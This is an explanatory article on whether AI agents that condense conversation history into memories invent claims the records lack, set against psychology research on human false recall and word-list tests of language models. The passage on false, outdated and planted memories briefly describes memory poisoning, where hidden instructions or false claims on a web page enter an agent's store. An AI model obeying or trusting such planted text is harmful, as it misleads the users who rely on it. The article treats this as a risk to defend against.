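# Whether AI agents form unsupported beliefs when they condense their memories

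## How agents condense experience, and when a memory lacks a source

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal over many steps, reading messages, calling software tools and using the results to choose its next step. Some agents run for weeks or months as personal assistants, coding assistants or customer-service staff. They accumulate far more history than the model can read at once, so developers have them save short statements about what happened. A statement such as "the user prefers morning meetings" can replace a dozen conversations, and the model may later read it without seeing any of them.

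People who study a list of related words often recall a related word that wasn't on the list. Agents that compress their records might similarly write down statements that fit a familiar pattern but appear in no record. Whether they do depends partly on how the compression works and partly on what counts as a memory without a source.

### Why the memories sit outside the model

A language model learns during training, and it isn't retrained after every conversation. The only new information it has while working is in its context window, the text it can read with each request. An agent with no other storage therefore starts every session with no memory of earlier ones. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the same code every Monday and retries the repair that crashed the program on Friday.

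Larger context windows help less than one might expect. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue that weeks or months of working with a user will outgrow any window, and that real conversations change topic. For example, a user might mention being vegetarian, spend hours on programming questions, then ask about dinner. The one useful sentence is then followed by thousands of irrelevant ones, and models use distant text less reliably. Their memory system, also named Mem0, cut token costs by more than 90% compared with a model that rereads the whole history (providers charge by the token, a word fragment). It also cut the 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, by 91%.

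The agent stores text outside the model and copies a small part of it into the context window when a request calls for it. The store holds two kinds of text. Episodes are records of what happened to the agent, such as a conversation, a tool result or one attempt at a task. Derived memories are statements the agent writes from one or more episodes and keeps for later use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation selects what may be useful instead of storing the history word for word. Evolution merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards what seems worthless. Together, formation and evolution make up consolidation, the step in which a model extracts, merges or rewrites episodes and older memories into derived memories. During this step, the wording starts to differ from the record.

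### One conversation, step by step

In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent ends up with the memory "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". To add detail to the example, suppose the agent drafts invoices. On January 5 it dates one 01/05/2026, and the user says it should be 05/01/2026.

Mem0 handles such an exchange in two phases. In the first, extraction, a language model receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation. It returns candidate facts from the new pair, such as "The user changed the invoice date to 05/01/2026". The summary was itself written by a model and is refreshed from time to time by a separate process, so extraction works partly from condensed text. A mistake in the summary can distort a fact that appears to come directly from the conversation.

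In the update phase the system turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and fetches the ten stored memories nearest to it. A model then chooses one of four operations. ADD creates a new memory, UPDATE extends an existing one, DELETE removes one that the new information contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged. Chhikara and colleagues tested a version that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. On January 5 the natural choice is ADD. On January 12 the store already has a nearly equivalent memory, so the model may choose NOOP, and the store then won't show that the correction happened twice. Or the model may choose UPDATE, and by February 1 the entry may read "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY." The user never wrote that sentence; the model inferred the preference from three corrections.

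Chhikara and colleagues tested how well Mem0 answers questions, not whether everything it stores has a source. On LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each, Mem0 scored 26% higher, in relative terms, than OpenAI's memory. LoCoMo also contains questions that the conversations cannot answer, where the right response is to say so. Those could have been a fair test for invented memories, but Chhikara and colleagues left them out because the dataset gave no reference answers for them.

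LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers similar functions in a Python library called LangMem. The library extracts information from conversations, consolidates memories, invalidates old ones, and can also rewrite the agent's instructions. LangChain's general guide to agent memory describes two layouts. A collection holds many small, separate memories, while a profile is a single document about the user that the model regenerates or patches whenever something changes. LangChain warns that profiles become error-prone as they grow, and that with collections some models insert too much while others update too much. The layout also matters for unsupported memories, because a fully regenerated profile passes every sentence through the model again at each update, whereas an entry in a collection may go untouched for a year.

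Extraction and merging can stay close to particular facts, but reflection is meant to produce general statements. It originates in *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which an early ChatGPT model ran 25 characters in a simulated small town. Each character had a memory stream, a time-stamped list of observations such as "The refrigerator is empty". The model rated every new entry for importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the character reflected. The program showed the model the 100 latest records and asked for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them. The program then searched the stream with those questions and asked the model for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the records that supported it. One insight about a character named Klaus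 Mueller was that he is devoted to studying gentrification, for which the model cited four records.

The insight then entered the stream beside the observations, and later reflections could build on it. This produced a tree of memories in which only the leaves recorded actual events. The program always requested five insights, even if the records supported only two. The model that wrote each insight also supplied the record numbers, and the program stored them without checking whether those records supported the claim. The recorded link from a memory to the episodes behind it is called provenance. It lets an inspector find the right records, but the inspector still has to check whether they support the memory.

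Retrieval closes the loop. In March the user asks for a project timetable, and the system has to decide which memories go into the prompt. *Generative Agents* used a simple sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term is scaled to between 0 and 1, and relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to the request's. Before scaling, recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the system last retrieved the memory, which gives 0.89 after one day, 0.30 after ten days and 0.03 after thirty. Because each retrieval resets recency, a broad statement that applies to many requests keeps a high score while the scores of the episodes it is based on fall. The model that drafts the timetable may well receive "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" without any of the three corrections.

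### What current products do

The large laboratories' products follow much the same steps, and during 2026 they have moved further toward consolidating memories in the background. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added a process called dreaming, which goes through many past chats and writes memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announces a more capable version, which Bonifacic (2026) reported on June 4 in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT used to save individual facts as a list and now builds a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read a summary of it and correct or dismiss details. OpenAI's *Memories*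 explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, waits until a thread of work has gone idle, then writes summaries and other memories to files on the user's machine.

Anthropic also uses the word dreaming, in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026), for a scheduled process that looks across many sessions for recurring mistakes, shared preferences and ways of working on which several agents have converged. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, says the process takes an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts, and produces a new store with duplicates merged, stale entries replaced and "new insights surfaced". The old store stays intact, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes an audit log that shows developers which agent and which session a memory came from.

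Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes Memory Bank, a service that extracts information from a conversation and then consolidates it with older memories. By default it saves "stated or implied" likes, dislikes and patterns, which allows the model to go beyond what the user typed. Memory Bank also keeps revisions that show the extracted text beside the final fact, so an inspector can see which step introduced a claim.

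Background consolidation adds no delay to the conversation and can draw on many sessions at once. But LangChain points out that an agent that writes memories during the conversation can notify the user immediately, and a user who sees "is European" appear on the screen can object. When consolidation runs overnight, no user is there to object. One response is to store conclusions separately from evidence. The system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) does this with separate networks, which keep summaries and changing beliefs apart from recorded facts.

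### Four grades of support

Every generalization goes beyond the episodes behind it; otherwise it would be a copy, and the agent would gain little from it. *Generative Agents* introduced reflection because agents made poor choices from raw observations alone. When an agent named Klaus was asked who he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. With reflections available, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research. No observation stated this shared interest, so a claim can't be faulty merely because it is unstated.

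In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) reserve "memory" for facts extracted from what a user wrote and "inference" for conclusions the user never stated. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has told the system nothing about her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a model can plausibly guess at all of them. Their research tool gives every inference a confidence score and a link to the source messages. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate good conclusions from bad ones, since both can be unstated. It also doesn't match products that store implied preferences alongside stated ones.

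A memory is supported if its full meaning follows from the episodes available when the agent wrote it. A memory that asserts anything more is unsupported, even if it is true. "Follows" does not mean deductive proof here, since no number of corrections can prove a preference. Memories are instead sorted into four grades by how strongly the episodes support them, and all but the last grade count as supported.

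| Grade | How the episodes bear on the memory | Example from the three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Restated | One episode contains the claim, in the same words or others | "On January 5 the user changed an invoice date from 01/05 to 05/01." |
| Entailed | Several episodes together guarantee the claim, though none contains it alone | "The user has put the day first on three invoices." |
| Reasonable inference | The episodes make the claim much likelier than its rivals without excluding them | "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY." |
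| Unsupported | The episodes contradict the claim, contain nothing on the point, or leave strong rivals standing | "The user is European." |

The line between the last two rows is hard to draw. One useful test is whether the episodes would be surprising if the memory were false. Someone indifferent to date formats would be unlikely to correct the same thing three times in four weeks, so the corrections are good evidence of a preference. But someone from outside Europe might easily make all three, since most of the world writes the day first, including Australia and India, and India alone has more people than Europe. The corrections make it less likely that the user is American, but they barely change the odds between a Spaniard and an Indian.

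If the user had insisted on putting the month first, "is American" would have been a much better guess, because few other countries write dates that way. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and only the facts about the world differ. A memory's grade also depends on its episodes as well as its wording, so "is European" would move up the table if the user had once mentioned renewing a Portuguese passport.

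Whether a memory is supported also depends on its scope and wording. A user who asks for day-first dates on invoices may have no preference and only be following a client's requirement. "Wants day-first dates on these invoices" is therefore safer than "prefers DD/MM/YYYY", and "probably prefers" is safer than either if the next task doesn't involve invoices. Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a memory is supported, so they will also disagree about any count of unsupported memories.

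Another of Du's examples is less sound than it looks. A customer-service agent handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. Hundreds of approvals make it reasonable to infer that such customers usually get a replacement, but they do not establish the seven-day limit. The agent would also need refusals on day eight or a document that states the policy.

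### False, outdated and planted memories

A memory can lack support and still be true. The user who corrects the invoices may live in Lyon, and "is European" would then be a lucky guess. A supported memory can also be false, since "prefers DD/MM/YYYY" can be a fair conclusion from the record and still be wrong about the person. Support is easier to audit than truth because checking it requires only the memory and the episodes, while checking truth requires asking the user or finding evidence outside the record.

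Outdated memories had support when the agent wrote them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later asks what is open for take-out. The old system suggests restaurants in Singapore. The company's remedy is to revise memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This revision is sound if a later conversation shows that the user went. If the system makes it only because the date has passed, the new memory is unsupported, since the user may have canceled the trip.

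An attacker can plant a memory by hiding an instruction or a false claim in a web page. The agent reads the page and copies it into its memory store, and later sessions treat it as fact. A planted claim has a source in the record, but an unreliable one. The page shows only that its author made the claim, so a memory that omits the attribution goes beyond its evidence. Still, the model did not invent the content. Defences against attackers, such as tighter limits on who may write to the store, do not stop the model from adding claims from its own general knowledge.

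### Five tests of resemblance to human false recall

An unsupported memory might be a slip, a copying error or a guess. Comparing it to human false recall is a more specific claim that relies on two ideas from psychology. The first is a schema, which is general knowledge of what something is usually like, such as what an office contains. The second is the distinction between verbatim traces, which store the exact details of an experience, and gist traces, which store its meaning. On one account of false recall, people rely on the gist when the exact details have faded, and the gist also fits things that never happened. An error in an agent's memory resembles this pattern to the extent that it passes five tests.

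1. Absence: the claim appears in none of the text that the model read.
2. Fit: the claim agrees with a schema that the episodes call up.
3. Excess: such claims turn up more often than claims that are equally absent but fit no schema.
4. Firmness: the agent holds the claim as firmly as it holds memories with real sources.
5. Loss of detail: the error becomes more common as the exact record disappears.

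Showing that a memory has no source is harder than it sounds, because the model reads older memories, running summaries and the developer's instructions as well as the conversation. Google Cloud recommends that developers who define their own memory topics supply worked examples of good extraction, and a detail from such an example could leak into a real user's memories. An investigator who searched only the chat log would mistake that detail for an invention. The same search would also fail to find a source for planted claims.

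An error's fit with a schema proves little by itself, since almost any error can be made to look plausible afterwards. The excess test guards against this by using a comparison group. If an agent records "is European" for 5% of users who write the day first in dates, the schema is a more likely explanation when the agent never records "is left-handed" for those users than when it does so for 5% of them too. A cleaner design gives one agent a user who asks for invoices and another a user who asks for a hospital shift plan, with no occupation mentioned in either history. If schemas influence what the agents record, the first should record more accountants and the second more nurses.

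Many stores hold plain sentences with no field for confidence, so an invented claim and a well-sourced fact look alike however confident the model was in each. A store can therefore pass the firmness test too easily. Better evidence is whether the agent hedges when asked about the invented claim, and whether it acts on that claim as readily as on a real memory. Where a system does record confidence, as the tool of Monteiro and colleagues does, one can compare the scores directly.

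The loss-of-detail test best separates gist-based error from a standing habit of guessing. If a model writes "is European" just as often with the full transcript in view, it is over-interpreting, not forgetting. Du describes a process called summarization drift that might create the conditions for the human pattern. Each round of compression drops rare details, so that by the third pass an instruction such as never to call the production database directly has vanished and only a generic version of the history remains. Du offers this as an illustration, without measurements, and it concerns omission, which can occur without adding anything false to the store. To pass the test, an experiment has to hold the episodes fixed, vary how much exact detail survives, and find that unsourced claims that fit the schema increase as detail is lost.

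## How people come to recall what was never presented

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese read lists of related words to students and found that they sometimes recalled a related word that was missing from the list. The result attracted little notice until Roediger and McDermott (1995) repeated the experiment in *Creating False Memories* and added tests of confidence. Psychologists now call the method the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) paradigm, and several groups have also run it on language models. One list includes bed, rest, awake and other words related to sleep, but not "sleep" itself. A word that the studied material strongly suggests but does not contain is called a critical lure.

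In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered; they had been told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard and 40% of the critical lures. Afterwards they saw a mixture of old and new words and rated how sure they were about each.

| Kind of word | Students called it old | Students were sure it was old |
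|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, on no list | 21% | 4% |
| Unrelated, on no list | 2% | 0% |

The bottom rows give the comparison needed for the excess test. Students almost never accepted an unrelated word, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. They accepted the lures almost as firmly as the words that had been presented.

The second experiment used longer lists, and false recall rose to 55%. Students recalled half of the lists right after hearing them and did arithmetic after the others. Later, when they judged that a word had been on a list, they had to say whether they remembered hearing it or just knew it had been there. For the lists they had already recalled, they claimed to remember hearing 58% of the lures and 57% of the real words. For the lists followed by arithmetic, the figures were 38% and 41%. An earlier attempt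 at recall seems to strengthen the illusion, perhaps because a student who has already written a lure such as "sleep" has a real encounter with the word to remember. An agent that writes a wrong statement and rereads it later is in a similar position.

These rates come from lists that psychologists designed to produce false recall, and even among such lists the rates vary widely. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 of them in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of subjects falsely recalled "window", "sleep", "smell" and "doctor" after the relevant lists, but only 10% falsely recalled "king". So the 40% and 55% rates don't show how often people misremember in daily life, and they would poorly predict how often an agent misremembers ordinary invoices.

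### Sentences that nobody heard

Bransford and Franks (1971) ran an experiment closer to what an agent does when it merges episodes. They took a sentence that combined four simple ideas, in which ants in a kitchen "ate the sweet jelly which was on the table", and made shorter sentences from it that each expressed one, two or three of the ideas, such as "The jelly was sweet" and "The ants in the kitchen ate the jelly". Subjects heard these shorter sentences mixed with others from unrelated stories and answered a brief question about each. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow.

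In the test, subjects judged whether they had heard each sentence before and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Counting "old" answers as positive and "new" answers as negative gives a scale from −5 to +5. The more of the four ideas a sentence contained, the higher it scored, whether or not subjects had heard it, and the complete sentence scored highest. According to the original abstract, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, which distributes a computer version of the experiment, subjects spontaneously integrated separate sentences into ideas fuller than any one of them. The following year, Bransford and Franks (1972) concluded in a review, *The abstraction of linguistic ideas*, that people use sentences to communicate ideas but do not store them as units of memory.

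The parallel with consolidation is in how the material is arranged. A DRM lure is a single word that a dozen others suggest. In consolidation, several records about the same subject arrive at different times, separated by unrelated records, and result in one statement that is fuller than any of them. Mem0's UPDATE operation does this explicitly.

Although subjects were wrong to think they had heard the combined sentence, it usually follows from the short ones. If all the short sentences concern the same ants and the same jelly, it would count as entailed on the four-grade scale. The risk is that a merger assumes a connection the sources don't establish. Suppose one conversation mentions that the user is flying to Berlin in March and another that the user is meeting a client in March. "The user is flying to Berlin to meet a client" seems like a harmless way to combine them, but neither conversation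 establishes that the client is in Berlin or that the meeting is the reason for the trip.

People are good at keeping different stories apart. Bransford and Franks also tested sentences that mixed ideas from two stories, and subjects rejected them firmly. In a later version of the experiment, *Modality of presentation and blocking in sentence recognition memory* (Flagg and Reynolds, 1977), subjects rejected 96% to 100% of such sentences. In Mem0's update phase, the model itself has to tell apart texts that the system chose because they are similar.

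Bransford and Franks overstated their claim that almost no exact wording survives in memory. Flagg and Reynolds had 24 students listen to the sentences and 14 read them on a screen. Only the readers could tell old sentences from new ones, probably because the printed words left an extra trace of their form. In a second experiment, with 15 readers in each group, students never saw the complete sentence during study, yet it averaged 1.61 on the confidence scale, against 1.02 for single-idea sentences they had read.

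The second group in that experiment read all the sentences about one idea in a row. This raised the average score for new sentences of one to three ideas from −0.22 to 0.92, as expected if grouping makes merging easier. But the score for the complete sentence fell to 0.72, which the merging account doesn't predict.

Subjects were readier to call a sentence "old" when it combined more ideas, and a little surer when they did. The usual averages obscure this because they combine confidence ratings for "old" and "new" answers. *The effects of complexity on confidence ratings in linguistic integration* (James, Hillinger and Murphy, 1977) separates them. When students wrongly called a concrete sentence old, their mean confidence was 3.0 if it contained one idea and 4.2 if it contained all four. For abstract sentences, it rose only from 3.5 to 3.9. The share of sentences they called old changed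 much more than their confidence did.

A harder objection is that people may never have merged the sentences. James and Hillinger (1977) argue in *The role of confusion in the semantic integration paradigm* that the sentences resemble one another so closely that confusion alone predicts the same results. Vandierendonck (1983) reached a similar conclusion in *Note on the Abstraction of Linguistic Ideas*, using a theory of similarity that counts shared and distinct features. A person might remember separate, overlapping fragments and accept the full sentence because it matches so many of them. A yes-or-no test can't easily distinguish this from remembering a merged idea. This is much less of a problem with an agent, because an inspector can check whether its memory store contains the merged sentence.

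A related experiment is also in some doubt. Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, told subjects that turtles sat on a log and a fish swam beneath them. Subjects later tended to accept that the fish swam beneath the log, which follows from the scene. A Bulgarian replication by Rachev in 2025 did not find the predicted statistical interaction, and a replication database classes its outcome as uninformative.

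### A missing shelf of books and a retold story

Brewer and Treyens (1981) tested people's memory for a room instead of a word list. They asked each subject to wait in what looked like a graduate student's office, fetched the subject after 35 seconds, and then gave an unexpected memory test in another room. Of 30 people who wrote down what they had seen, 29 recalled the desk and the chair. Nine recalled books, which belong in an office but weren't in this one. That was one more than the number who recalled a skull that was in plain view but doesn't belong in an office.

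Familiar routines can also lead people to recall things that were never presented. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) gave people short stories about routines such as visiting a doctor. Readers tended to confuse actions the story mentioned with actions the routine only implied, and the confusion grew as they read more stories about the same routine. When a story told the steps out of order, readers often recalled them in the usual order. However, they remembered departures from the routine better than routine steps when the departures affected the character's goal. A customer-service agent that condenses hundreds of nearly identical returns works with similarly repetitive material.

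Lew and Howe connect this to distinctiveness. They argue that items that don't belong to a schema are easier to remember and less likely to lead to false recollections than items that do. *Memory for the usual* (2022) points out that less is settled about details that neither fit nor contradict a schema.

Frederic Bartlett ran the oldest and most loosely controlled of these studies, described in *Remembering* (1932). He had English readers read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, twice and write it out 15 minutes later, then again after weeks, months or even years. The retellings grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts, who go to battle alongside a man in the original, had a smaller part or disappeared.

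Bartlett quoted and interpreted these versions but gave almost no statistics, and the readers may have felt free to tell a good story. People invented far less when Gauld and Stephenson (1967) told them to be strictly accurate. Bergman and Roediger (1999) repeated the study with proper scoring and found that people recalled less and distorted more as the delay grew to six months. So Bartlett's effect is real, though some of the embellishment in his book probably came from the readers' storytelling style. Bartlett also ran a version in which each person read only the previous person's retelling. This version is closer to an agent that keeps rewriting its own old memories, because the original is unavailable after the first retelling.

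### Two explanations of the missing word

According to Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, a person who hears "bed" stores both a verbatim trace (that word, in that voice) and a gist trace of what it means. The two form in parallel, so the gist trace isn't a worn-down copy of the verbatim one. "Rest" and "awake" each leave a new verbatim trace but strengthen the same gist trace, so after a dozen words the person has a dozen faint verbatim traces and one strong gist trace.

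People forget the details of a word list faster than its theme. A later question about "bed", which was on the list, may revive a verbatim trace, and the person remembers hearing it. "Sleep" was not on the list and has no verbatim trace, but it feels familiar because it fits the theme better than almost any word that was. If the memory of the theme is strong enough, the person can even falsely remember the voice saying "sleep".

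Verbatim traces can also protect against error. A person asked whether a list included "sofa" may recall that the word was "couch" and answer no. Brainerd and Reyna call this recollection rejection. It works well when the false item has an obvious counterpart on the list. "Sleep" has no single counterpart, so a person would need to recall nearly the whole list to reject it.

The rival account, activation and monitoring, explains false recall without a separate store of gist. Hearing "bed" activates the mental entries for associated words, including "sleep", and hearing a dozen words like it activates "sleep" repeatedly. The person may well think of "sleep" while listening to the list. At the test, the person must judge whether they heard the word or only thought of it, which is the monitoring step. False recall happens when the word comes to mind easily and the person misjudges where it came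 from.

Both theories predict the basic result, so psychologists have looked for cases where their predictions differ. Roediger and three co-workers (2001) compared 55 lists and found that false recall rose with the strength of association from the list words to the lure, with a correlation of 0.73. This finding favours the activation theory. Supporters of Brainerd and Reyna's theory replied that strongly associated words also tend to share meaning, so the correlation doesn't show which theory is right.

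Lists without a common theme are a cleaner test of whether false recall depends on meaning. Huff and Hutchison (2011) used words such as "slope", "reindeer" and "corn", which are connected to "snow" only through words missing from the list ("ski", "sleigh" and "flake"). People still sometimes recalled "snow". Lists of words that only sound alike also produce false memories of another similar-sounding word. Both results are hard to explain with a theory based on meaning, unless "gist" is defined so broadly that it covers almost any resemblance.

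Results after a delay favour fuzzy-trace theory over the activation account. McDermott (1996) tested some subjects immediately and others after two days, and after two days they recalled the lures more often than the words they had heard. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that true memories will fade first because they rely on verbatim detail. Activation should fade within seconds, so it can't easily explain false recall two days later. Defenders of activation can say that people stored the thought "sleep" when it occurred to them, but then they have to explain why that thought outlasts the stored words.

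Both processes probably operate, in proportions that depend on the material. For an agent, the loss-of-detail test helps to tell them apart. Errors that become more common once the transcript is gone match the fuzzy-trace pattern. If the agent makes errors while it can still see the full transcript, they look more like strong association with poor checking of where a word came from.

### Why a faded memory leans on expectation

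Neither theory says whether filling gaps is a defect. From a statistical point of view it is often the best policy. Take an office like the one Brewer and Treyens used, and suppose that 90% of such offices contain books and 1% contain a skull. Suppose also that a visitor who sees an object keeps a usable trace of it with probability *r*, and never forms a trace of something that wasn't there. The visitor searches for a trace of books and finds none. Bayes' rule gives the chance that there were books anyway:

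P(books | no trace) = 0.9 × (1 − *r*) / [0.9 × (1 − *r*) + 0.1]

The numerator is the probability that the office has books and the visitor has lost the trace of them. The 0.1 in the denominator is the probability that the office has no books, in which case no trace could have formed. The same formula works for the skull, with 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.99 in place of 0.1.

| Chance that a trace survives (*r*) | Books, given no trace | Skull, given no trace |
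|---|---|---|
| 0.95, just after the visit | 31% | 0.05% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 0.5% |
| 0.10, much later | 89% | 0.9% |
| 0, nothing left | 90% | 1% |

Just after the visit, having no memory of books is good evidence that there were none, because the visitor would almost certainly remember them. As *r* falls, that evidence weakens, and the visitor's belief moves back toward what they would have guessed without entering the room. Below an *r* of about 0.89, "books" becomes the better guess, even though the visitor has learned nothing new. The skull never becomes a good guess, so the same calculation explains both why the errors fit the schema and why they increase as detail disappears.

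For sizes and other quantities, the corresponding rule is a weighted average:

best estimate = *w* × remembered value + (1 − *w*) × typical value

The weight *w* is the variance of the typical values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the memory's error. If the two are equal, the best estimate lies halfway between the remembered value and the normal one. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) found that when people reconstructed the sizes of fruits and vegetables from memory, their answers were pulled toward the normal size.

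Compression also brings in the same prior. If a memory has room for only one phrase about the visit, "a graduate student's office" is a good choice, because anyone who knows such offices can rebuild the desk, the chair and the books from it. In information theory, recording an outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Under the assumed figures, books take 0.15 bits, their absence 3.3 bits and a skull 6.6 bits. Common things need little space because the reader will assume them anyway, but exceptions have to be recorded separately. If "no books" is dropped for lack of space, whoever expands the phrase will add books that weren't there.

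Guessing from prior knowledge is more accurate than laboratory results suggest. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) objected that experimenters who remove the books from an office create exactly the kind of scene in which prior knowledge fails. In the example, a visitor who has no memory trace left and answers "books" much later will be right 89 times out of 100. But Bayes' rule justifies only the answer "there were probably books", and Brewer and Treyens' nine subjects listed books as something they had seen. The rule also assumes that the 90% figure is correct. A visitor who learned about offices in one country may apply the wrong figure in another, just as a language model may apply its training data to a user who is nothing like the people in it.

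### Consolidation as training

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) turns this idea into a working model of the brain. One network represents the hippocampus, the region that captures new events quickly. It stores each event after a single exposure and can restore the whole event from a fragment. A second network, a variational autoencoder, represents the slower cortex. It compresses each input into a small set of numbers, rebuilds the input from them, and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference between the original and the rebuilt version.

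During simulated rest, the first network receives random noise and settles into one stored event after another. The second network trains on these replays and gradually learns what events have in common, until it can rebuild most of a scene by itself. The model then needs the first network mainly for details that the second fails to predict. Later recall combines the two, and learned regularities fill in wherever no specific detail survives.

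Spens and Burgess's model made some of the same mistakes people make. The handwritten digits it recalled looked more typical than the originals. Given DRM lists, it also recalled associated words that were not on the lists. These distortions came from the same learning that let the network generalise, so Spens and Burgess didn't have to add a separate source of error.

In the simulation, replay changes the network's connections, whereas an agent's language model usually stays fixed and the agent consolidates its memories by writing text. The language model has already learned what offices, invoices and customers are typically like before it works with a particular user. The simulation therefore makes it plausible that a generative network will fill gaps in sparse records with typical content, but it doesn't show how often a language model will do so when it has the full record and instructions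 to be accurate.

### How much detail survives

Alba and Hasher (1983) thought that psychologists had taken schema theory too far. In *Is Memory Schematic?* they described the processes that schema theories rely on, in which people select what fits, reduce it to its meaning, interpret it, integrate it with what they already know, and reconstruct the rest when asked. If memory depended only on these processes, people would remember little beyond what their schemas already contain. Alba and Hasher collected evidence that people often keep exact wording and incidental details. The readers in Flagg and Reynolds' experiment are one example, and so are the people in Bower's who remembered goal-related departures from routine.

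One reply is that schema theory does not require details to be lost. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemes*, define schemas as higher-order structures that help explain how old knowledge interacts with new information, which allows for memory of both. Brewer and Treyens likewise described recall as a mixture of what a person saw and what the schema supplied. Fuzzy-trace theory adds that verbatim traces exist, as Alba and Hasher insisted, but fade faster than memory for the gist. On that reading, a test after five minutes and one after six months can support opposite conclusions about the same memory. This reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that only the abstracted idea is stored.

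Another reply concerns when the schema affects recall. *Time Course of Schema Effects* divides the explanations into those that place the effect during reading and those that place it later, when the reader tries to remember. Anderson and Pichert (1978) showed that the later stage matters. Their subjects read a story about a house from the viewpoint of either a burglar or a home buyer and wrote down what they recalled. Some then switched viewpoints and tried again without rereading, and they recalled details they had left out the first time. For example, a subject who had omitted the leaking roof as a burglar could recall it as a home buyer. The detail had been in memory all along, but the first viewpoint had kept it out of the report.

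An agent can make the same two kinds of error. A model may write "is European" into its memory store, or it may read an accurate note about date formats and add "European" only when it answers. The second error leaves the record intact, so a better question can still improve the answer. The first error can be repaired only while the original transcripts exist. If the developer has deleted them to save space, no change of viewpoint will recover a detail like the leaking roof, and Alba and Hasher's reassurance about people does not apply to that agent.

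## Word-list tests of false memory in language models

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of word-list test that Roediger and McDermott gave students. They told the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment and had it study 120 words, 15 from each of eight lists. It then labeled 48 words as old or new. Of these, 24 were words it had studied, eight were the critical lures for the studied lists, and 16 were connected with four lists it hadn't seen.

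GPT-4.1 accepted all the studied words, 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the unrelated new words. Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with the human effect, but only the direction is the same. The students accepted lures almost as often as words they had heard (84% against 86%), while GPT-4.1 accepted lures about a ninth as often as studied words. Each test also had only eight lures and 16 unrelated new words, so the gap that matters for the excess test comes from an average of slightly less than one mistake of each kind per test.

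Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models that anyone can download, rejected every lure, but Cao and colleagues ran them only once per condition. A model with GPT-4.1's error rate would still reject all eight lures in about 38% of tests (0.886⁸) if its answers were independent, so rejecting all eight is weak evidence that a model never accepts lures.

The classic lists are also well known, so a model may reject "sleep" because it was trained on descriptions of the experiment. When Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tried these lists on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model named the missing words. GPT-4.1 may have recognized the lists too, in which case 11.4% is too low an estimate for unfamiliar material. Zou avoided this problem by making new lists from published data on which words people associate with each other.

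### Reading the list instead of remembering it

Cao and colleagues also copied the arithmetic that Roediger and McDermott put between study and test, and GPT-4.1 still recognized every studied word. Arithmetic takes up a student's attention while the memory of the list fades, but it only adds text to a model's context window. The list stays there for the model to reread, so the test is closer to an open-book exam than to a memory test.

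Larger models also resisted lures in an April 2025 draft of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026). The published version drops the lure test but measures how well models retain exact text. Six open models repeated strings of 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven digits. De Langis and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets a model look back at earlier parts of its context, where the text stays intact and can be copied.

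The same models did much worse when they had to reverse 15 digits, with accuracy ranging from 0% for the weakest to 83% for the best. These are small or older models, and a current one would probably do better. The contrast still matters for agents, because a model that copies perfectly may make mistakes when it consolidates its memories.

*The Price of Meaning* (2026) gives much the same explanation for why the language models it tested accepted no lures. It argues that the models could check each word against the literal text in their context, an external record that people lack. A memory system that compared only meanings could not make this check and accepted 20.8% of lures.

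Many agents search their memory stores by comparing meanings. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested that step alone, without a language model to judge the results. They turned the words of 24 DRM lists into embeddings and counted a new word as "old" if its similarity to the studied words exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, the procedure accepted no unrelated words but accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%).

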